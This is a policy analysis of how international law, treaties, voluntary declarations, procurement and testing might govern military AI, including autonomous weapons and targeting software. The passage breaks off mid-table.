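Reviewers can ask for an artillery shell's accuracy figures, but much of the information about an AI system belongs to the company that built it. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of experts among the things that may keep this information from reviewers. An AI system's accuracy figures can also mislead if an enemy has tampered with its training data or learned to fool it. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for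 a military vehicle.

Buchan also worries that neural networks are opaque. If nobody can explain how a system tells soldiers from civilians, a good record may be "more luck than judgement". This goes too far, because a good record over many varied trials is evidence even without an explanation, and doctors prescribe some drugs on that basis. The harder problem is that war creates conditions that the trials did not include. To address this, Buchan advises that engineers should have to satisfy reviewers that the system is predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and reject it if that is not enough.

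It is hard for outsiders to know whether reviewers are this strict, because states do not have to publish their reviews. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, points out that the reviews have no international oversight and no agreed standard. It fears that states will interpret the duty narrowly and reach different conclusions about the same technology.

The ICRC asks states to share their procedures for reviewing weapons, but not necessarily the results, and some states have shared their procedures. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017) collects information on how states conduct these reviews. Goussac and Liivoja think such openness can build confidence while there is no international inspection system. Sharing procedures can show that a state has lawyers and a review process, but not whether the lawyers have ever rejected a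 weapon.

### A duty of human control instead of a banned weapon

General drafting also offers an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban needs a definition that separates forbidden machines from permitted ones, and Frank Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that diplomats were wrong to look for such a definition. Autonomy is not a separate class of object that inspectors can count, as they could count missiles or tanks under older treaties. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and an inspector cannot see from the outside how far the weapon depends on a person. Engineers also have no agreed line between "automatic" and "autonomous".

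Sauer prefers a positive duty to keep humans in control of force. To carry out an attack, forces find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, engage it and assess the result. Under this duty, states would decide which of these functions a machine may perform and which a person must, whether the machine uses modern AI or much older electronics.

The answer would depend on the circumstances. Sauer would let a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles by themselves, but would require a person who understands the situation to trigger every shell fired from a tank's AI-assisted gun in a city.

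The duty of control covers cases that a ban would miss. Suppose a tank gunner fires whenever a box on the screen turns red. A ban on weapons that attack without human action would not apply, because a human pulls the trigger, but the duty would, because the gunner does not know enough to make a decision. But a soldier can more easily check a list of banned weapons than judge whether a gunner knew enough. Sauer accepts that no single standard fits every case.

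Sauer also concentrates on selecting and engaging targets and leaves aside the earlier steps, where much decision-support software operates. States could extend the duty to those steps, but they would then have to decide how closely staff must check the intelligence, a question Maven already raises.

### Lawful systems and unlawful use

Assaad and Dorsey conclude that Lavender and the Gospel could, in principle, pass an Article 36 review and still contribute to unlawful attacks. They see the main problem in how forces use such systems, which produce many targets and encourage staff to rely on unverified results. Their evidence comes from reports about Gaza, and Israel disputes the reporting on Lavender. Their legal point does not depend on those reports, because reviewers assess a system's expected use and cannot assess each strike.

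A strict reviewer could close part of this gap. If a staff expects the software to suggest a hundred targets a day, that is its expected use, and the reviewer could approve it on the condition that each target gets a minimum check. Commanders would still have to meet that condition under pressure, with no reviewer present.

Assaad and Dorsey want armed forces to consider the law at every stage of a system's life, from planning to use in the field. They say that designers should make it possible to examine how the system reaches its results, and that armed forces should reject systems that cannot support lawful use. They doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into the software.

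Klonowska finds that decision-support systems have mixed effects on compliance with the law. Their statistical errors can lead forces to attack the wrong people. But the systems can also analyse the indirect consequences of an attack, such as a hospital losing power, which widens what a commander can reasonably consider under proportionality.

*Techno-legal tinkering in war* therefore proposes a standard of "reasonable reliance", under which commanders should actively question whether it is reasonable to rely on a system in the situation at hand. The confidence scores that many systems display are not enough to decide this, because legal doubt also depends on what else the commander knows. Klonowska reports that armies struggle to interpret such scores and have experimented with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often.

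Reasonable reliance is a technology-neutral rule, so it would still apply if armies replaced every system now in use. But "reasonable", like "meaningful", is a vague word in Canfil's sense. Klonowska also finds that constantly adjusting the software changes what commanders regard as reasonable. An army that has relied on a system for two years without an obvious disaster may come to treat a quick glance at the output as a sufficient check.

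### Who supplies the missing detail

Governments often read general rules in their own favour. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, gives examples from counterterrorism after 2001. The treaties had not changed, but states began to speak of "expanded imminence", which let them claim self-defence against more distant threats. They also began to speak of "signature strikes", attacks on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose names they often did not know.

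Kgomosotho sees a similar danger in policies that promise to "mitigate" bias in military AI, because human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination. This comparison is less convincing because a promise to reduce software errors does not cancel a legal duty. Still, a state accused of discrimination might well cite the word "mitigate" in its defence.

Self-serving readings do not always succeed. According to Kgomosotho, many states have rejected the new counterterrorism terms, and the law of treaties requires interpreters to respect a text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose. Canfil's experiment also suggests that lawyers have less room to bend a word that is broad but clear.

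The best reply to the charge that general rules are imprecise is that courts, manuals and practice can add detail without a new treaty. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Another court could apply the same test to a commander who relied on a computer-generated target list. But it would probably do so years after the strikes, and it would need records that armies rarely release.

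Legal experts can write a manual sooner. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out how international law applies to cyber operations, and Klonowska is now managing director of a manual on AI in warfare. Manuals do not bind states, and more detail does not always mean more restraint. Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that advice from a commander's legal adviser could take the place of a formal review, but such advice would be a poor substitute for reviewing a complex AI system.

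States can also learn from one another's practice. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed good practices for autonomous weapons, including for legal reviews. But Goussac and Liivoja point out that national reviews apply existing law and don't create new norms or promote a common interpretation of existing ones. If one army's lawyers require ten minutes of checking for each target and another's require one minute, the two armies have different standards, and only a body with authority over both could choose between them.

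### Accidents and escalation

Even a precise reading of the law of war would leave much of the safety problem unsolved. Reviewers must foresee how a system will affect civilians, so they should catch some dangerous faults, but they have less reason to catch faults that endanger the army's own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The rule of distinction protects civilians but not an attacker's allies, so an army could field a system prone to such errors without breaking it.

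The law of war provides even less guidance on escalation. Goussac and Liivoja want reviewers to consider the law on the use of force when a system informs decisions about self-defence. Reviews could then cover early-warning software, but reviewers would still have no legal limit on false alarms to apply. Sauer expects unregulated autonomy in weapons to increase the risk of escalation. Sauer's duty of human control is more useful because a person who must approve an attack at least has a chance to stop it. But the duty, like the existing pledges on nuclear weapons, does little about bad advice from a language model. A lawyer reviewing such a model would find no rule on how consistent or cautious its advice must be.

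## Second approach: agreements and institutions designed to be revised

States could close that gap with a precise rule, such as one setting how often a language model must give the same answer to the same question before a military staff may use it for crisis advice. The figure would soon be out of date, because developers replace their models within months. The second approach therefore pairs detailed rules with a process for revising them, which works only if governments can agree on each revision.

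### How a treaty can change

Governments normally change a treaty by negotiating an amendment, which each then ratifies at home. This can take years. The amendment usually binds only the states that accept it, so two versions of the treaty may apply at once, and an army may have to follow stricter rules than its enemy.

A framework treaty makes it easier to add new subjects because it sets out general duties and lets states attach protocols later. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has worked this way since 1980 and now has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would not change the other five, and a state could reject it without leaving the convention.

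Other treaties put their details in an annex or schedule, which states can change by a simpler procedure. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an unusually strong version of this procedure. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical. The decision binds even members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still takes an ordinary amendment.

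Review conferences bring members back together, often every five years, but do not oblige them to change anything. An expiry date puts more pressure on them, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons lapsed this way because too few states renewed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a safer version. It required a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

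Members also need to know when a rule is out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a board of scientific advisers for this. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could have done the same for rules on military AI, but its mandate excludes military uses.

Finally, a treaty can give a court or a meeting of its members authority to interpret it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some chemicals for law enforcement but does not say whether police may spray drugs that act on the central nervous system. Russian forces used such a drug in 2002, when they pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 100 hostages died. In 2021 the convention's members declared, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the law enforcement exception does not cover such use, and they did not have to amend the treaty to do so. A similar body for military AI could decide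 whether an officer who looks at a target for 20 seconds has exercised human control.

### The chemical schedules in 2019

The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows how a schedule can change. In March 2018 someone used a novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, but they were not on Schedule 1, the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals.

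Members can change the schedules without a formal amendment if the change is only technical or administrative. The procedure has five steps:

1. A member sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty. The head has 60 days to assess what the change would involve.
2. The organisation's Executive Council, which has 41 members, must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
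3. If the Council recommends adoption and no member of the treaty objects within another 90 days, the change passes.
4. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session. It tries for consensus first, but after a delay of 24 hours it can decide by a two-thirds majority.
5. The change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the organisation announces it.

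The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal the following month. The Council backed the first proposal in January 2019 but took longer to back Russia's. The conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, about 13 months after the first proposal. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after that proposal.

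Canfil objected to detailed treaties on the grounds that this change needed the agreement of the country that had invented novichoks. That may be right politically, but the rules did not require Russia's agreement. Two-thirds of the members present and voting could have overruled Russia, so it had a reason to bargain for its own list instead of simply refusing.

Twenty months is fast for a treaty, but whether it is fast enough for software depends on what the schedule lists. The United States had to revise its threshold for supercomputers six times between 1991 and 2001, or about once every 20 months. A treaty with this procedure could barely have kept up, and only if every proposal had succeeded. A schedule that named AI models would be out of date immediately, but one that named functions, such as ranking people as possible targets, might last for years. States could also attach duties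 to each function, such as keeping records of how analysts checked the output.

The procedure also depended on members choosing to use it. A Soviet chemist had publicly described novichoks in 1992, before the treaty existed, yet members did not change the schedules until the Salisbury poisoning embarrassed them. They had less to settle than they would with AI, because they were adding substances with known chemical structures to a list, not agreeing on how closely a person must check a computer's suggestion.

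### The consensus rule in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is formally easy to extend, but its members adopt decisions by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes this as giving any determined state a veto. The latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The rule is hard to satisfy. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99^128). The actual odds are usually better, because governments watch one another and many go along with texts they merely dislike. But the odds fall to zero if even one government firmly refuses.

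The parties have not always made full use of their meetings. Their annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, and delegates skipped the general debate. The detailed work takes place in the group of governmental experts. Its 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

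By then many governments wanted to move on to a treaty. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year earlier the General Assembly had asked the parties only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

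The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty because an "instrument" may be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote yes and still oppose new law. During the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If most of those 98 states belong to the convention, they are still a large majority of its 128 parties.

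When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal session, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

The main proposal came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, who wanted 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a draft within one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the delegates weakened the wording:

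| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
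| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia also argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. China was not among the five states that had voted against the October resolution, but Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes its position as strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban.

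Accounts of the result differ sharply. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcoming a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons. Deen's headline calls the outcome a dead end. The final wording supports a reading between the two. The experts must now work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, which goes further than listing its elements. But they do not have to include a prohibition, the parties will not decide whether the text is binding until the experts have drafted it, and any one party can still block it.

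There is still a serious argument for the consensus rule. Majority voting would let the parties adopt a protocol sooner, but the United States and Russia could decline to join it, and it would then not bind two of the states whose weapons matter most.

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate one outside the convention. States did this for landmines in 1997 and later for cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on whether the next two years produce anything useful and whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act. Such a treaty can influence states that haven't joined by making a weapon disreputable, but it can also lose members when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

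### Wider military AI at the United Nations

Even a strong protocol on autonomous weapons would leave out most decision-support software. The UN began to address the wider subject on 24 December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it. Russia and North Korea voted against it, but the United States and China did not. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which led to the 2025 report on military AI.

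In a second resolution, 80/58, adopted in December 2025, the Assembly arranged informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva during 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count these UN discussions as a new forum on governance and norms. Participants in an informal exchange do not have to approve a treaty text, which makes it easier for governments to attend but also lets them discuss targeting software without accepting any obligations.

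In summer 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. On 20 October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced that the centre would launch another UN forum on military AI two days later, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The forum would bring together governments, companies and researchers, but Geiss was vague about what it would do. The centre also plans separate work on the use of AI by armed groups, and a voluntary framework for companies, because their design decisions help determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate lawfully.

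The joint funding shows that five rival nuclear powers are willing to pay for a place to study the problem. It is little evidence that they would accept rules that came out of it, since two of them had opposed even the call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. An informal Security Council expert group on technology, peace and security also met for the first time on 18 November, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Council can adopt binding decisions, but any of the same five powers can veto them.

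### Summits and voluntary declarations

Governments have moved faster outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which also involve companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that the United States and China endorsed. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not.

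The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, went much worse. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its Pathways to Action, and Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused. The text was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. It drew on a report by a commission of experts, who wanted people to remain responsible throughout a system's life and states to bar AI from authorising nuclear strikes.

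One explanation for the drop is that governments sign general principles more readily than practical commitments. But the US government had also changed between the second and third summits. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to using AI, so the administration might have rejected a vaguer text too.

The United States presented the first version of its own project, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit in February 2023 and a revised version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states say they will, among other things, test their systems throughout their life cycles, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that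 behaves in unintended ways.

A single government can quickly revise a voluntary text like the declaration, which lets it weaken the text as well as improve it. The United States rewrote the declaration within nine months, less than half the time that the change to the chemical schedules needed to take effect. But the November version dropped the February version's clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

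| Text | Date | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (REAIM) | February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration | Revised November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action (REAIM) | September 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
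| Resolution 79/239 on military AI | December 2024 | 159 votes | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Voted against |
| Pathways to Action (REAIM) | February 2026 | 35 states | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons | October 2026 | 163 votes | Voted against | Did not oppose | Voted against |

None of these six texts legally binds the states that supported it. A voluntary text may still change what armies do if officials use it at home. Five regional consultations that UNIDIR ran in 2025 with the summits' organisers provide some evidence of this. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that several governments said the summit texts had informed their national strategies and legal reviews of weapons. African states reported a burst of new AI strategies in 2024 and 2025, which participants credited partly to the previous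 round of consultations. These accounts come from the governments themselves, some of which would probably have written a strategy anyway.

### What other governments want

The consultations covered Asia and the Pacific, Europe and North America, the Middle East and West Asia, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Afina found broad agreement on respect for international law and on the need to turn principles into working procedures. Participants asked, for example, when the law requires human involvement in the process that leads to a strike, and whether pressing a button is enough.

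Governments disagreed about what "responsible" military AI means. Some wanted international talks to focus on preventing AI from making weapons more lethal. Others thought that, given how armies now fight, adopting AI was the responsible course as long as they obeyed the law. A technical annex could not settle this disagreement, because the two groups wanted the rules to do different things.

Governments that refused to sign a summit text did not always oppose it. Some had no national policy on military AI and felt unable to endorse an international one first. Some said they saw the 2024 text only when they arrived at the summit, too late to get approval from several ministries at home. Some Latin American states objected to its mention of nuclear weapons because they feared it might make those weapons seem legitimate. Governments in other regions thought the summits could easily make progress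 on AI and nuclear weapons.

Many governments preferred to keep formal talks inside the UN, where they know the rules of procedure and every state has a seat. They worried about who chose the countries invited to the summits, and some saw the summit process as led by the West. They also pointed out that each government can implement a non-binding text as it likes, which may favour countries with advanced AI industries. Small foreign ministries also lack the staff and money to follow negotiations in several places at once, and the officials in charge change jobs so often that knowledge of earlier meetings is lost.

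Confidence-building measures were popular in every region, and participants wanted rival blocs to develop them together. Several governments also wanted to know how talks on autonomous weapons relate to talks on military AI in general. Currently, a government could argue in one forum that targeting software should be discussed in the other.

### One central body or many overlapping ones

Matthijs Maas's 2025 book analyses AI governance as a "regime complex", meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. The description fits military AI well, because the Geneva experts, the General Assembly, the Security Council's informal group, UNIDIR's forum, the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration all address some of the same issues, and none can overrule another.

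Maas had earlier examined the alternative, a central body, with Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body has more political weight, costs less to attend and makes it harder for a government to pick the forum with the weakest rules. But states take a long time to create one, and it may adapt slowly once it exists. It also has to choose between strict rules with few members and loose rules with many. The three researchers conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but getting stuck with a bad one could be worse.

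A central body for military AI could turn out badly because the states that would have to create it include those that insisted on a veto over autonomous weapons at the Geneva conference. They would probably demand the same veto again, and it would then cover every military use of AI, not only autonomous weapons. With several forums, a refusal in Geneva does not stop 35 states from agreeing on practical measures in A Coruña.

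Agreements on different problems also need different members. Rules on whether attacks are lawful should cover as many armed forces as possible, since any of them may buy targeting software. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among them on AI in early warning would do more for stability than a General Assembly vote of any size. A small group could also revise its agreement more easily. Safety standards depend on the people who build and test the systems, many of whom work for companies and have no seat at a treaty conference.

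Overlap disadvantages weaker states most. The United States can send separate teams to Geneva, New York and the next summit, while a small country may have to choose one. Powerful governments can also use one process to avoid another, for example by citing a voluntary declaration as a reason not to negotiate a protocol.

A shared scientific panel would relieve some of this without giving anyone a new veto. It could tell all the forums which military uses had changed and which definitions no longer fitted, and each forum would then decide what to revise. UNIDIR's centre is the closest to such a panel, and its findings might be harder to dismiss as propaganda because rival powers fund it. But UNIDIR relies on voluntary contributions, so any of the five nuclear powers could stop paying if it disliked the centre's findings.

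## Third approach: testing, procurement and confidence-building

An army can test software before using it, or write a safety condition into a contract, without waiting for a treaty. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists eight ordinary military tools that can govern AI: national strategies and principles, research funding, procurement, doctrine, operating procedures, rules of engagement, training, and plans for retiring old equipment. Rival states can also take practical steps together, such as giving notice of exercises or agreeing how their ships should behave when they meet.

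Most of these measures do not limit what a state may own, so governments accept them more readily than a ban, but can also abandon them more easily. Persi Paoli and Afina concede that such controls vary in strength from country to country, and that states harmonise them only as far as this brings a military advantage.

### From requirement to retirement

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, divides a typical purchase into six phases. If a navy wanted an unmanned patrol boat that can recognise other vessels and fire on attackers, officials would assess the need, specify what the system must do, look for suppliers, choose one, manage the contract and delivery, and review the result. With software, several of these phases often run at once.

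Officials can start by asking whether to buy the boat at all. Goussac and Boulanin want them to establish why the navy needs AI, whether a boat without it would do the job, and whether the navy has the resources to use the AI-equipped boat lawfully. These questions are easier to ask before the navy has paid for the boats and retrained its crews, because an honest answer after that could embarrass many people.

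Next, officials have to turn principles into requirements that somebody can test. "Reliable" is too vague. A limit of one fishing boat in 10,000 wrongly identified as an attacker is precise enough, but proving that a system meets it takes a great deal of work. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the navy would need about 30,000 error-free trials. A limit of 1 in 100 would need only about 300, but it would allow 100 times as many mistakes. Few navies could stage 30,000 encounters at sea, so most of the trials would have to be simulations. Goussac and Boulanin caution that simulations and field tests give only a partial picture of how a machine-learning system might fail.

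The contract then specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. It can require the supplier to provide the documents lawyers need for a weapons review and to allow a new assessment whenever the system changes. In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract wording on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if forces cannot use a system in line with the department's ethical principles.

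Independent testing is important because suppliers have an interest in good results. In November 2025 Britain began piloting an "AI Model Arena", which scores companies' models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks. Fixed benchmarks have a weakness, though, because engineers can keep adjusting a system until it passes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Repeated tuning for those conditions can make the weapon perform worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical landscapes.

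Once the boat is in service, commanders can limit it through rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may use their weapons. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest confining a system to a defined area, requiring it to check in with a human after a set time, and requiring a more senior officer's permission before it fires without confirmation. Operating procedures can specify what the boat must do if it loses its radio link, as some armies' procedures for drones already do.

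GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit, also recommends that armed forces keep an audit trail. The trail would record the model's settings, its training data, every software patch, its outputs and each human intervention. If the boat fired on a fishing vessel, investigators could find out which version of the software was running and whether the operator had ignored a warning. A similar record for the Maven Smart System could show investigators what part the system played in the strike on the school in Minab, although the public would learn the answer only if the Pentagon released it.

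Updates are harder to control. The commission wants armed forces to repeat their checks after significant updates, and to test more often any systems that learn in use. The US directive on autonomy in weapons also calls for new reviews after "substantial" updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define the term. A contract could fill this gap. For example, the navy might keep a fixed set of test images, run every new version on them, and order a full retest if more than a small share of the answers changed. This would be quick and cheap, but it would miss any change that affected only vessels not shown in the test images.

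At the end of the boat's life, the navy might sell or donate it to a poorer country. Persi Paoli and Afina warn that old software may contain security flaws and that a system can carry over patterns learned in its first deployment. A boat that learned to recognise fishing vessels in the North Sea could misjudge the different ones off West Africa. They recommend testing and retraining a system before any transfer.

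### Buying faster

Armed forces are trying to shorten this process because software changes much faster than ships. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told British members of parliament that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin looked at how three countries have responded.

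| | Faster purchasing | Stated safeguard | What remains unclear to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine** | Military units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products | A legal and ethical review of products | How reviewers carry out the review |
| **United States** | The Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months | The directive on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's ethical principles | How officials apply these on a compressed timetable |
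| **United Kingdom** | Limits of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones | Expert checks at the start of each programme | How the new purchasing model takes account of promises on responsible AI |

Goussac and Boulanin argue that faster buying need not weaken these safeguards. When officials talk to suppliers earlier and more often, they have more chances to ask whether a product is necessary. When suppliers deliver a system in small steps, someone can take responsibility for each step. This is plausible, but they present it as an opportunity and give no example of officials stopping or changing a purchase as a result. They also warn that close contact can let companies shape what the armed forces think they need.

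### Choosing systems for closer scrutiny

Thorough testing is too expensive for every program, so armed forces need a way to choose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two criteria, and a system needs extra oversight if it meets both:

1. It cannot work without machine learning or other AI methods, and those methods bring particular risks. For instance, the system might misidentify targets, escalate unpredictably, or perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
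2. At least one of its AI functions contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it.

The patrol boat meets both criteria. Software that predicts engine failures does not meet the second. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, does not meet the first, because its simple tracking is predictable. The researchers list Project Maven and Lavender among the systems that qualify. They call all such systems "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", a confusing name for software whose suggestions an analyst has to approve. But the test is useful because it avoids the legal dispute over whether targeting software is a weapon.

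Some dangerous systems could still fall outside the criteria. Early-warning software reports a missile launch but may not advise anyone how to respond, so a government could argue that it does not meet the second criterion. A cyber tool that shuts down a power grid might not count as using lethal force. The first criterion also leaves out failures that have nothing to do with AI, such as an old database that still lists a school as a military building.

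### Trust in a machine's advice

Many of these controls rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how well people do this. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could change their answers after seeing advice that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI system.

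People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes another experiment, which used a simulated drone strike. Participants briefly saw images of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide from an unmarked image whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in more than half of cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about 50%.

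Neither experiment tested officers doing their own jobs. Some deference was also reasonable, because participants were unsure of their answers and nobody had told them the robot was guessing. The second result is still troubling, since an officer in a hurry may be just as unsure and know just as little about the software's quality.

More recent work describes in more detail how the problem might arise in a headquarters, though it mostly reviews older research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who may overrule the system. GC REAIM describes anchoring, in which a first estimate of civilian casualties keeps influencing an officer after better information arrives. It also warns that commanders who rely on software for years could lose the ability to judge proportionality without it.

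The nine-country study suggests that a short introductory training course could turn wary beginners into overconfident ones. The study cannot prove this, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not teach anyone. But the possibility is a good reason for armies to measure what officers do after a course, not just record that they attended.

One way to measure this is to plant errors in an exercise. Suppose the software makes 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong, and three officers review them:

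| Officer | Suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions caught | Errors among approved suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Rejects 10 at random | 10 | 1 on average | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Checks the evidence | 10 | 5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |

The second and third officers reject equally often, but only the third reduces the error rate. An army that records how often its officers reject suggestions therefore also needs to know whether the rejected suggestions were wrong. Instructors know the correct answers in an exercise, but in war the army may learn them much later, if ever.

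GC REAIM recommends that designers also provide "defeaters", which are signals or outside evidence that give an operator a reason to doubt the system's output. The patrol boat's system, for example, might display "armed vessel" next to a note that the camera image and the radar track disagree.

### The leverage of suppliers

Governments depend on private companies for much of this technology, which limits what they can demand. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, describe a trade-off between competence and control. A state wants competent suppliers, who do their best work with few restrictions, but it also wants enough control to stop them from neglecting its needs, developing something dangerous or letting the technology reach a rival.

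In their theory, fast technological change pushes a government towards giving companies freedom, and strong rivalry with another power pushes it towards control. They trace four combinations in US policy on autonomous weapons:

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
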